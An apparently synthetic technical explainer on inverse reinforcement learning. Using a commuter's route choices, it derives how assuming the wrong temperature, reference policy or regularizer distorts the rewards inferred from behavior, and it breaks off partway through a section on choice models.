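# How a wrong policy regularizer, temperature or reference policy distorts rewards inferred from behavior

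## What reward inference assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function that scores each action in each situation and searches for behavior with a high total score. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 with two uses in mind: reinforcement learning might serve as a model of how people and animals learn, and an inferred reward function might help engineers build a machine that does well in a particular domain.

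Driving was an early application. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, trained a model on the route preferences of over 25 taxi drivers across more than 100,000 miles, and used it to infer a driver's next turn, route and destination. A simple example of such inference is a commuter who leaves home each weekday and reaches a fork, where one road leads over a bridge and the other through the old town. An observer logs the turns and wants to know what the commuter cares about.

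Suppose the log shows the bridge on 80 mornings and the old town on 20. The commuter may find the two routes almost equally good, may find the bridge far better but miss the turn one day in five, or may mostly follow a navigation app that recommends the bridge by default. The log fits all three explanations, but they imply different reward functions. An IRL method therefore needs a behavior model, an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behavior, which it uses to infer the reward function from the log. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no such model will ever be exactly right for people, because a complete one would solve many of the main questions of psychology and decision science. Misspecification is the difference between the assumed rule and the process that produced the log.

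If the goal is only to build a car that drives like the commuter, a wrong reward function does no harm as long as it yields the right driving. But someone who wants to know the commuter's preferences, perhaps to plan a new road, needs the reward function itself to be right.

### States, policies and the inverse problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has states (the junctions, plus anything else that matters, such as the hour) and actions (the turns available). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. The reward r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s, such as minus the minutes that the next stretch of road takes. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in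 state s.

The inverse problem is to find r, given π, the transition probabilities and γ. In practice the observer has only a log of behavior, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if the agent keeps returning to every state, its action frequencies in each state converge to the policy. Starting from a known policy separates errors caused by a finite log from errors caused by the assumptions, which a longer log will not reduce.

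### The regularized objective

The simplest behavior model is that the demonstrator maximizes expected discounted reward and nothing else. As an account of evidence it is close to useless, because a constant reward function makes every action optimal and so explains any log at all. A common remedy is to assume that the demonstrator also pays a penalty that depends on the policy itself. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as the expected value of

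Σₜ γᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − Ω(π(·|sₜ)) ],

where Ω, the policy regularizer, is a strongly convex function of the action probabilities. Strong convexity guarantees a single best policy for each reward function. With the entropy penalty defined below, a constant reward predicts a coin toss at the fork, and a log of 80 to 20 rules it out.

The observer has to assume three things about Ω, the first of which is its form. The standard choice is negative Shannon entropy, Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is lowest when the commuter spreads choices evenly and highest when the commuter always does the same thing. Tsallis entropy generalizes Shannon entropy and gives the penalty −(k/(q−1))·(1 − Σ π(a|s)^q), with constants k > 0 and q > 1. With k = 1, this approaches the Shannon penalty as q falls toward 1. Under some Tsallis penalties, sufficiently poor actions have a probability of exactly zero, which never happens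 under the Shannon penalty.

The temperature λ multiplies the penalty and sets the penalty's strength relative to reward. It has the same units as reward, here minutes. A higher λ makes the choice probabilities more even, and as λ approaches zero, the probability that the commuter takes the best road approaches one.

The demonstrator may also have a reference policy ρ, a default from which the penalty measures departures. The penalty is then λ Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)), which is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from ρ. A commuter's default might be a navigation app's recommendations or last year's habits. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that a uniform ρ gives the plain entropy objective up to an additive constant, so an observer who uses Shannon entropy implicitly assumes that the commuter has no default.

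### From reward to behavior and back

The Shannon case has a short solution. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a now and following the best regularized policy afterwards. At each junction the commuter chooses probabilities to maximize

Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − λ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

At the maximum, no small shift of probability from one turn to another can raise the total, and this requires Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) to be the same number for every action. That number is V(s), the value of being at the junction. Rearranging gives

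π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Because the probabilities sum to one, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), which is a smoothed maximum of Q(s,a) over actions. Q also satisfies Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], where s' is the next state.

We can invert the formula to infer values from how often the demonstrator chooses each action. The difference in Q between two actions is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the demonstrator takes the bridge on 80 mornings and the other route on 20, and we assume λ is 5 minutes, we infer that the bridge is better by 5 × log 4, or about 6.9 minutes.

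A reference policy changes the solution by one factor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, give it as

π(a|s) = ρ(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

with V(s) = λ log Σ ρ(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ) when the actions are finite in number. What now counts as evidence of preference is the ratio of π to ρ. If the app's default already sends the commuter over the bridge on 80 mornings in 100, the same log implies that the two routes are worth exactly the same.

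### Three behavior models

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavior models. The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions of the highest value. Under this model, someone who sometimes drives through the old town must value both routes equally, and the 80-to-20 split between them gives no further information about the reward.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for error by making action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where β = 1/λ is the rationality coefficient and Q* is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. The commuter may take a wrong turn at one junction, but Q* is calculated as if they will make no mistakes at later ones.

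In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of present and future choices, which is the Shannon case just solved. The model builds on the method that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) for noisy and imperfect records of real driving. Economists developed the same structure independently, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the IRL and econometric versions as a single model.

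The Boltzmann-rational and MCE formulas look almost identical but can predict different behavior. Consider a commuter who cares only about time, with λ = 5 minutes and no discounting. The bridge route takes 30 minutes, or 60 if the commuter takes the wrong exit after the bridge. The old town route also has a second fork, but it takes 31 minutes in total whichever branch the commuter chooses. A Boltzmann-rational commuter compares the best continuations, 30 minutes against 31, and drives through the old town on 45% of mornings. For an MCE commuter, the second fork in the old town is worth an extra 5 × log 2, or about 3.5 minutes, because choosing at random there adds no time. The fork after the bridge is worth almost nothing extra because the wrong exit is so much slower. The MCE commuter therefore takes the old town route on 62% of mornings, even though it is slower than the best bridge route.

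Skalse and Abate defend the preference as plausible bounded rationality, giving the example of a traveler who chooses a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections they might miss. Whether or not people generally reason this way, the observer has to decide whether this commuter does. An observer who interpreted the 62% using the Boltzmann-rational model with the correct λ would conclude that the old town route was about two and a half minutes faster, when it is actually a minute slower.

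### What correct inference leaves open

Even an observer with the right behavior model cannot recover the reward function completely. Taking logarithms in the Shannon solution and substituting for Q gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

The policy determines only the first term. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can stand in for V, and that each choice gives a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. They explain this by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown values, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent values, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. On a map with ten junctions and two turns at each, the observer has ten independent probabilities from which to infer twenty unknown rewards. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for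 continuous state spaces in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They use least squares to pick one representative reward, but this choice is a convention and adds no knowledge of the demonstrator.

Two reward functions that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, a change of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state (averaged over next states when the reward depends only on s and a). In the commuter's case, this could mean adding a bonus for arriving at the bridge and subtracting it, adjusted for discounting, when the commuter drives off. Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for all policies. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Jeon and colleagues show that it also leaves the best regularized policy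 unchanged, whatever the form of Ω. We can't tell from the log whether the commuter enjoys the bridge or only what lies beyond it, but this doesn't matter for choosing among policies on the same roads.

### How to measure an error in a reward function

Because of this freedom, the numerical distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of how wrong an inferred reward is. If r is the commuter's reward in minutes, then 100r is the same reward in hundredths of a minute. The two are numerically far apart but express the same preferences. Conversely, 0.001r and −0.001r are very close numerically, but the first favors the fastest route and the second favors the slowest.

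A better test is whether two reward functions have the same optimal policies. This is enough for an observer who will follow the inferred reward to its exact optimum, but it ignores how the reward functions rank suboptimal policies. Two reward functions can both rank the bridge first but differ on whether the old town is better than a long detour along the coast, which matters to anyone choosing among routes that avoid the bridge.

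The stricter test is whether the model recovers the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same ordering exactly when one can be converted into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and, where rewards may depend on the next state, changes that keep each action's expected reward the same. A correctly specified Boltzmann-rational or MCE model recovers the ordering, but the optimality model does so only in trivial environments.

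Both tests give a yes or no answer. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provides a graded measure. It replaces each reward function with a standard representative, which removes shaping, and rescales it to unit length, which removes the multiplying constant. It then measures the distance between the results. In the version Skalse and Abate use, this distance runs from 0, for identical orderings, to 1, for exactly opposed rewards.

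The STARC distance is useful because it bounds regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one. When someone switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the true reward lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For the worst such switch, the loss is also at least some positive constant times the distance. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.856 between one STARC distance and regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure. Estimates of the distance are much rougher in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2, although the true distance is zero.

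The bounds concern the worst case, so a large STARC distance means that some policy change would go badly, but the change actually made may still be harmless. The bounds also hold for only one environment at a time. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities or the discount factor differ at all from those behind the demonstrations, two rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well can be a full 1 apart in STARC distance. Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the choice. These results all assume a correct behavior model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives separate theorems for incorrect models.

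### Two opposite meanings of "temperature"

Papers in this field use "temperature" for both λ and its inverse, sometimes within a few lines of each other. For example, the appendix on misspecified experts in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the learner a "temperature" η and the expert an "inverse temperature" ηᴱ, though both symbols stand for the same kind of quantity.

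| Work | Symbol | Name in the work | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belomestny and colleagues | λ | temperature | λ |
| Chen and colleagues | ε | temperature | λ |
| Skalse and Abate, MCE model | α | weight | λ |
| Skalse and Abate, Boltzmann-rational model | β | temperature | 1/λ |
| *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | η | temperature, inverse temperature | 1/λ |

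A "high temperature" thus describes an erratic commuter in the first two rows and a nearly faultless one in the fourth.

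## Derivations for a wrong temperature

Suppose an observer has the right form of regularizer and the right reference policy but the wrong temperature. The commuter acts with temperature λ, and the observer assumes λ'. Under the Shannon penalty, the true reward satisfies

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

The observer knows π, puts λ' in place of λ, and picks some function v of the state to stand in for the unknown V. The inferred reward is then

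r'(s,a) = λ' log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s')].

Multiplying the first equation by λ'/λ turns its leading term into λ' log π(a|s). Subtracting the result from the second equation removes the logarithms and leaves

r'(s,a) = (λ'/λ) r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = (λ'/λ)V(s) − v(s).

The inferred reward is therefore the true reward multiplied by λ'/λ, plus potential shaping. Neither change affects the policy ordering, so the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero however wrong λ' is. If the commuter's temperature is 5 minutes, the 80-to-20 split means the bridge is better by 6.9 minutes. An observer who assumes a temperature of 10 minutes infers a difference of 13.9 minutes, and one who assumes 2.5 infers 3.5, but both rank the commuter's options correctly.

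A wrong temperature also leaves the ambiguity in the reward unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this ambiguity to a proposition that the economists Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), the reward in general state and action spaces may also vary freely on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. These events are the same for every entropy-regularized optimal policy, so a wrong temperature can't add to them.

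The factor λ'/λ drops out of predictions if the observer uses λ' throughout. Choice probabilities depend on the reward only through r/λ, and dividing the inferred reward (λ'/λ)r by λ' gives r/λ again. Once the shaping term is determined, an observer who uses the inferred reward and λ' to predict the commuter's behavior on a new road network will make the same forecast as someone who knew the true temperature.

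### Other regularizers

The argument doesn't require the Shannon formula. Let the penalty be λF, where F is any fixed function of the action probabilities, and let π be the policy that maximizes expected discounted reward minus this penalty.

Multiplying the objective by the positive number λ'/λ doesn't change which policy is optimal. The objective becomes the one for reward (λ'/λ)r with penalty λ'F, so π is also optimal for the rescaled reward at the observer's temperature λ'. The same step works in reverse, so the rewards that fit π at temperature λ' are exactly the rewards that fit it at λ, each multiplied by λ'/λ.

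This argument covers the Kullback–Leibler penalty, where F is the divergence from ρ, and the Tsallis penalties, where the constant k acts as the temperature. If the demonstrator never takes a bad road under a Tsallis penalty, the log gives only an upper limit on how good that road is. The wrong temperature multiplies this limit by λ'/λ, along with everything else. The argument fails if the observer assumes the wrong F, for example the wrong Tsallis exponent q or the wrong balance between two penalties that the demonstrator adds together.

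The same result holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, even though it has no penalty on future randomness. Doubling every reward doubles Q*, so exp(βQ*) depends only on the product of β and the reward. Skalse and Abate proved that the model recovers the policy ordering at the correct temperature, and it still does at a wrong one because the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

### Adding the inferred reward to something else

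The factor matters once someone adds the inferred reward to a quantity in real units. Suppose roadworks will add 10 minutes to the bridge route, and a navigation assistant must decide whether to keep recommending it to the commuter. The bridge is actually worth 6.9 minutes more than the old town, so with the delay it is 3.1 minutes worse. An assistant that assumed a temperature of 10 minutes instead of 5 infers an advantage of 13.9 minutes, so it still recommends the bridge, with an apparent gain of 3.9 minutes.

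If λ' = 2λ, the learner infers a value of 2b for a benefit worth b. It will then accept any penalty up to 2b to get the benefit, for a net loss of up to b. If λ' = λ/2, the learner turns down the benefit whenever the penalty exceeds b/2, and so forgoes a net gain of at most b/2. An overestimated temperature can therefore do more damage here than an underestimated one, because a large enough overestimate can make the learner accept a penalty of any size, while an underestimate can never lose it more than b.

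The same problem arises when a planner adds up the rewards of several people. Suppose two commuters have temperatures of 2 and 8 minutes, and each would gain 6 minutes from a different road improvement. A planner who assumes a temperature of 4 minutes for both infers a gain of 12 minutes for the first commuter and 3 for the second. The planner still ranks each commuter's options correctly, but gives the more decisive commuter four times the weight of the other.

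### A temperature that varies by state

So far the temperature λ has been the same for every choice, but a commuter may choose carefully at a quiet junction and hastily at a busy roundabout. Suppose λ is 0.5 at the junction, where the better turn saves 1 minute, and 2 at the roundabout, where the better turn saves 1.5 minutes. The commuter then takes the better turn 88% of the time at the junction and 68% at the roundabout.

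An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 everywhere multiplies the log odds by 1 and infers savings of 2 minutes and 0.75 minutes. The observer gets the direction of each preference right but reverses their relative importance. If the city can keep only one of the two better turns open, this observer recommends the one at the junction, and the commuter loses half a minute per trip.

The general formula shows what has gone wrong. Write λ(s) for the true temperature in state s, and A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for the advantage of an action, its value relative to the value of being in the state. The Shannon solution makes λ(s) log π(a|s) equal to A(s,a). The true reward is A(s,a) plus shaping, while the observer infers

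(λ'/λ(s)) A(s,a)

plus shaping. Each state now has its own factor. Since the advantage includes everything that follows from an action, the distortion extends to later consequences as well as the immediate reward, and it can change which policy is optimal.

For example, suppose a driver can leave home by a hill road, which has no further turns, or by a valley road, which forks once more. The driver follows the MCE model without discounting, with a temperature of 0.5 minutes at home and 2 at the valley fork. The log shows the valley road on 70% of mornings and, on those mornings, the faster branch 60% of the time. The difference in total reward between two routes is the difference in their sums of λ(s) log π(a|s). For the faster valley route against the hill road this is

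0.5 log(0.7/0.3) + 2 log 0.6 ≈ −0.6,

so the hill road is the fastest way to work by 0.6 minutes. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 at both forks gets log(0.7/0.3) + log 0.6 ≈ 0.34 and recommends the valley. The driver goes that way so often because the MCE model gives a large bonus to a fork with a high temperature, and the observer mistakes most of the bonus for speed.

One response is to estimate the temperature in each state along with the reward. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes this for people working with robots, replacing the single β with a function β(s). In this model, the probability of a trajectory depends on the sum, over its states, of β(s) times the state's cost, where β(s) and the cost are each a weighted sum of the state's features. With one demonstrator, swapping the two sets of weights gives the same predictions, so we can't tell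 from the data which set describes what the person wants and which describes how reliably they act. To distinguish them, Lerner assumes that several people share one reward and differ only in β(s), but he did not run the experiments he designed to test this solution.

The solution also depends on the weighted sums. If the cost and β(s) could take any value in each state, we could double one state's cost and halve everyone's β there without changing any prediction. The shared reward helps only because the features limit how the cost and β can vary between states.

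### Several demonstrators in one log

A log often combines choices from people with different temperatures. Even if they all share one reward, the average of two choice probabilities with different temperatures doesn't behave like a choice probability with any single temperature. An observer who assumes some average temperature may therefore get more than the reward's scale wrong.

Suppose two drivers contribute equally to the log, one with a temperature of 1 minute and the other with a temperature of 4 minutes. At a fork where the better turn saves 1 minute, the first driver takes it 73% of the time and the second 56%, for an average of about 65%. Where it saves 8 minutes, the first takes it almost always and the second 88% of the time, for an average of 94%. An observer who assumes the average temperature, 2.5 minutes, overestimates the smaller saving as 1.5 minutes and underestimates the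 larger as 6.9 minutes.

A single assumed temperature distorts small and large savings differently because it can't be right for both. For small savings, the pooled log reflects the average of the two drivers' inverse temperatures. For large ones, the careful driver hardly ever errs, so nearly all the wrong turns are the erratic driver's, and the log looks increasingly like that driver's alone. An observer choosing between one improvement that saves 8 minutes and six that save 1 minute each would infer a saving of 6.9 minutes for the one and 9.1 for the six, pick the six, and give up 2 real minutes.

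At any one fork, the better turn is still the more popular one overall, because each driver takes it more often. The errors are worse if the drivers use different parts of the network. If the careful driver supplies most of the log in the north of the city and the erratic driver most of it in the south, the effective temperature varies by place, which leads to reversals like those in the previous examples.

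*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) gives each demonstrator a personal version of the reward, (θ* + εᵢ)·f(s,a), where f(s,a) lists the features of an action, θ* holds the true weights and εᵢ is demonstrator i's error. A difference in temperature is a special case of this model. A demonstrator whose temperature is half what the observer assumes acts as if εᵢ = θ*, which doubles every reward. The model doesn't determine the overall scale of θ*, because adding the same amount to θ* and subtracting it from every εᵢ changes no prediction. Fixing the scale requires a further assumption about the errors.

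### Demonstrators who are still learning

A single demonstrator can also produce a mixed log by getting better at the task. Suppose the commuter has just moved to the city, chooses at random for 50 mornings, and then settles into the 80-to-20 pattern. After 100 mornings the log is split 65 to 35, and an observer with the correct λ of 5 minutes infers that the bridge is better by 3.1 minutes instead of 6.9. After 500 mornings the estimate rises to 6.0 minutes, because the random choices are a smaller share of the log. If the commuter learns some junctions sooner than others, the estimates fall short by different amounts at different junctions until the log is long enough to dilute the early choices.

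*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. It compares two models of the learner. One model, the no-regret learner, leaves out temperature and assumes only that the learner's average shortfall against the best policy tends to zero over time. An observer can easily find out what this learner likes best by predicting that it will repeat the last action it took in the same state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these predictions exceeds the learner's own by at most the number of states.

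No method of inference can do better in general. The proof uses a learner who takes the same action every time. This behavior is optimal if that action is the only one with any reward, and also if all actions are equally good. An observer can't distinguish the two cases, so for any method of inference there is a learner for which the total error in the inferred reward grows in proportion to time. For example, if a commuter quickly learns the best route and never takes another, an observer can infer which route is best but not how much better it is.

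The second model is a Boltzmann learner, who chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)). Here R̂ₜ is the learner's current estimate of the reward, which converges to the true reward, and β is constant and known to the observer. The observer takes the frequency pₜ(a) of each action so far, calculates (1/β) log pₜ(a), and shifts the results so that they add up to a fixed total. For problems with a single state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error of this estimate at time t, with high probability, by a term of order

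(1/(βκₜ)) √(log T / t)

plus a term for what the learner has yet to learn. T is the length of the whole log, and κₜ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the log so far or under the learner's final policy. If the learner's cumulative error grows like √t, the average error of the observer's estimates tends to zero. A similar result holds for problems with many states, where the observer recovers action values instead of rewards.

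The factor 1/β seems to make rewards easier to infer from decisive learners, but κₜ has the opposite effect. As β rises, the learner takes the worst action exponentially less often, which leaves an observer with little evidence of how bad that action is.

The guarantee depends on knowing β. An observer who uses β' instead calculates (1/β') log pₜ(a), which converges to the true differences in reward multiplied by β/β'. The error then never falls below a fixed level, and its running total grows in proportion to time, as with the no-regret learner. Unlike in that case, the ratios between rewards are still correct, because β is constant. If β rises as the learner gains confidence, which the paper suggests as a model of exploration, the log is again a mixture of temperatures. The paper also acknowledges that to be exactly Boltzmann-rational, a person would have to know every action's value precisely,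 which is a lot to ask of someone with limited powers of reasoning.

### Limits and priors on the size of rewards

Many methods limit how large the inferred reward can be, and under such a limit a wrong temperature can distort the ratios between rewards as well as their scale. Suppose a commuter with a temperature of 5 minutes faces two forks, where the better turns save 3 and 9 minutes. An observer who assumes a temperature of 10 minutes would infer savings of 6 and 18 minutes. If the observer also assumes that no turn can save more than 12 minutes, the best fit is 6 and 12. Three savings of 3 minutes should be worth as much as one of 9, but this observer values the three at 18 minutes in total and the one at 12. An observer who assumed too low a temperature would infer savings smaller than the true ones, so the limit would have no effect.

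A prior, the plausibility assigned to each reward before any data arrive, has a similar effect that depends on the amount of data. For example, two junctions might have the same 80-to-20 split, with 100 mornings in the log for one and 10 for the other. The prior for each difference in reward is a normal distribution centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The table gives the most probable differences under two assumed temperatures, the first of which is correct.

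| Assumed temperature | Junction with 100 mornings | Junction with 10 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11.3 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

Doubling the temperature nearly doubles the first estimate but hardly changes the second. At a higher temperature, each choice is weaker evidence about the reward, so the prior cancels almost all of the inflation where data are scarce. The error therefore differs between junctions, as it did when the temperature varied by state.

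*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) examines how temperature and prior interact during an algorithm's updates. In its example, an expert always moves from a starting state to a good state rather than a bad one. The algorithm raises the good state's reward whenever its model of the expert does not make that move. As the assumed temperature tends to zero, a single update makes the model choose the good state every time. The model then matches the expert, so further updates only pull the reward back toward its prior value. As the temperature tends to infinity, the model keeps choosing at random, and the updates keep widening the gap between the two states' rewards.

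*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the issue affects most Bayesian methods of IRL, because their designers have to specify β. The paper tested four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior, in small grid worlds with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. It measured the difference between the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With more demonstrations, β explained more of the variation in this difference.

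### How the loss grows with the error

In an appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Victor Villin and colleagues bound the harm a wrong temperature can do. The learner assumes an inverse temperature η, while the expert's is ηᴱ, and the reward is a sum of known features with weights θ. The factor λ'/λ is then ηᴱ/η, so the expert acts exactly like one with weights (ηᴱ/η)θ and inverse temperature η.

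They then ask how much worse the expert's policy is than the policy the learner would consider optimal for the true reward. Their answer is that this suboptimality, ε, satisfies

ε ≤ (ηᴱ/η − 1)² · max θᵀCθ.

The first factor is the squared relative error in the inverse temperature. C is the matrix of second derivatives of the best achievable regularized value with respect to the weights, and it depends on the environment. The maximum is over the environments in which the learner can request demonstrations. θᵀCθ equals η times the average square of a trajectory's total advantage. An action's advantage is how much more reward it leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state. θᵀCθ is large when the policy often takes actions of very different value.

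The loss is quadratic because we compare the expert's policy with an optimal one. Suppose we take the policy that is optimal for cθ, where c is a number, and evaluate it under the true weights θ. Its value is highest at c = 1, where the slope in c is zero, so a small departure from 1 causes no loss to first order. To second order, the loss is proportional to the square of the departure and to the curvature at c = 1. If the curvature were constant, the loss would be half the bound. The bound is twice as large to allow for changes in curvature between θ and (ηᴱ/η)θ.

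Suppose the commuter has a true temperature of 5 minutes and makes a single choice between the bridge and the old town. The bound on the loss is 0.015 minutes if the observer assumes a temperature of 5.5 minutes and 0.058 minutes if the observer assumes 6, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the bound. If the observer assumes 10 minutes, the bound is 1.07 minutes, while the actual loss is 0.44.

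The result holds under two conditions. First, the rescaled weights must fit within the learner's limit on reward size, so (ηᴱ/η)‖θ‖ can't exceed a constant B. An expert who is much more decisive than the learner assumes can violate this condition. Second, the distance between the rescaled and true reward weights, counting only what demonstrations can reveal, must be at most 1/R. Here R is ηT(T+1) times the maximum size of the features, and T is the number of steps in a demonstration.

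The second condition is very strict for long tasks. Villin and colleagues use η = 20, T = 100 and features of size 1 in their experiments, which makes R equal to 202,000. For a reward whose identifiable weights have length 1, the proof covers relative errors in η of only up to about 5 in a million. The constant is a worst case, and the loss may well stay quadratic for much larger errors, but the appendix does not prove this. The experiments do not test it either, because their simulated experts always act with the learner's η.

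ε is measured in the learner's own regularized value, which includes an entropy bonus that rewards randomness in proportion to the assumed temperature. If that temperature is 10 minutes, the commuter who is optimal by this measure takes the bridge only 67% of the time. The real commuter takes it 80% of the time and saves almost a minute per trip by comparison, but counts as suboptimal for being too consistent. Someone who only wants the fastest route can optimize the inferred reward without the entropy bonus, and then the wrong temperature causes no loss.

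For a learner that does plan with the bonus, Villin and colleagues show that the learned reward's suboptimality is the usual statistical error plus ε, up to constants. More demonstrations reduce the statistical error but not ε, so that part of the loss is permanent.

### Known temperatures in reward transfer

The main results of that paper assume a known temperature, as is the norm in work on transferring rewards between environments. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows λ when they prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. The second environment removes the ambiguity of shaping but does not determine the scale, because doubling both λ and the reward leaves behavior unchanged in both environments. If the demonstrator is more careful in one environment than in the other, the observer infers the true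 reward scaled by a different factor in each, and in general no single reward fits both.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a value for the source temperature, that of the demonstrations, by setting it to 1 and measuring reward in units of it. For the commuter, one unit would be 5 minutes. This is legitimate, but the temperature of the policy they then compute for the target environment is in the same units. A designer who wants to set the target temperature or add a penalty in minutes still needs to know how many minutes a unit is.

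In their simulator of sepsis treatment, the optimal policy at a target temperature of 0.05 units gives the most likely of eight actions an average probability of 0.844. At 0.2 units, that average is 0.560. A designer who wants the first policy but believes the source temperature is a quarter of its true value will convert the target to 0.2 units and get the second policy.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong source temperature may harm both the recovered reward and performance in the target environment. They expect real demonstrations to come from different experts and institutions with different levels of noise. Such a dataset has no single source temperature, so setting it to 1 does more than choose the reward's units. The distortions caused by pooling the demonstrations carry over to the target environment.

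## Derivations for a wrong reference policy or a wrong regularizer

A wrong temperature multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, but a wrong reference policy adds something to it. Suppose the commuter has a default ρ, so the true reward satisfies

r(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')].

An observer who knows λ but believes the default is ρ' puts ρ' in place of ρ and some function v in place of V. Subtracting the true reward from the inferred one removes π and leaves

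r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log(ρ(a|s)/ρ'(a|s)) + shaping.

The middle term is positive for actions that are more probable under the default than the observer thinks. The observer therefore mistakes part of the commuter's habit for preference. The term is in minutes, like the reward. It is proportional to λ, so the same habit causes a larger error when the commuter is noisier.

Assuming a different temperature λ' can't fix this, because it multiplies both the true reward and the habit term by λ'/λ and leaves their relative size unchanged.

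### Habit mistaken for preference

As an illustration, suppose the bridge saves the commuter 1 minute, but an old habit gives it a default probability of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the old town. An observer who assumes a uniform default infers a saving of

1 + λ log(0.1/0.9) = 1 − 2.197λ.

| True temperature | Share of mornings on the bridge | Inferred saving from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 23% | −1.197 minutes |
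| 0.455 minutes | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 minutes | 86% | +0.451 minutes |

At a temperature of 1 minute, the observer wrongly concludes that the bridge is slower, and a commuter who followed the observer's advice would continue to lose a minute a day. At 0.25 minutes, the observer correctly identifies the bridge as faster but infers less than half of the time it saves.

An observer who corrects for a habit that does not exist also infers the wrong reward. If the commuter has no default but the observer assumes the one above, the observer infers a saving of 1 + 2.197λ, or 3.197 minutes at a temperature of 1 minute.

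The habit term is harmless shaping only if ρ and ρ' are the same. It is the reward that the observer would infer from someone who has no preferences and follows ρ, so the observer's model predicts ρ when given this reward. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so if the term were shaping, the model would predict the same behavior as it does with no reward, which is the observer's assumed default ρ'.

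It can, however, be a multiple of the true reward. Suppose the habit ρ is exactly how someone with the commuter's reward, default ρ' and temperature κ would behave on the same roads. Then the habit term equals (λ/κ)r plus shaping, and the observer infers (1 + λ/κ)r, which has the wrong scale but still orders policies correctly. A habit that the commuter formed by pursuing the same goals under the same conditions therefore does little damage. A habit formed on an old road network, or by following an app that optimizes for something else, generally distorts the ordering.

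### Why demonstrations can't reveal the default

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, writes the model with a reference policy in terms of log odds:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = β(Q(a) − Q(b)) + log(ρ(a)/ρ(b)).

This is a case of R. Duncan Luce's choice rule, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to a weight, here ρ(a) exp(βQ(a)). The log of choices determines the weights up to a common factor, but not how each weight divides into habit, ρ(a), and value, exp(βQ(a)).

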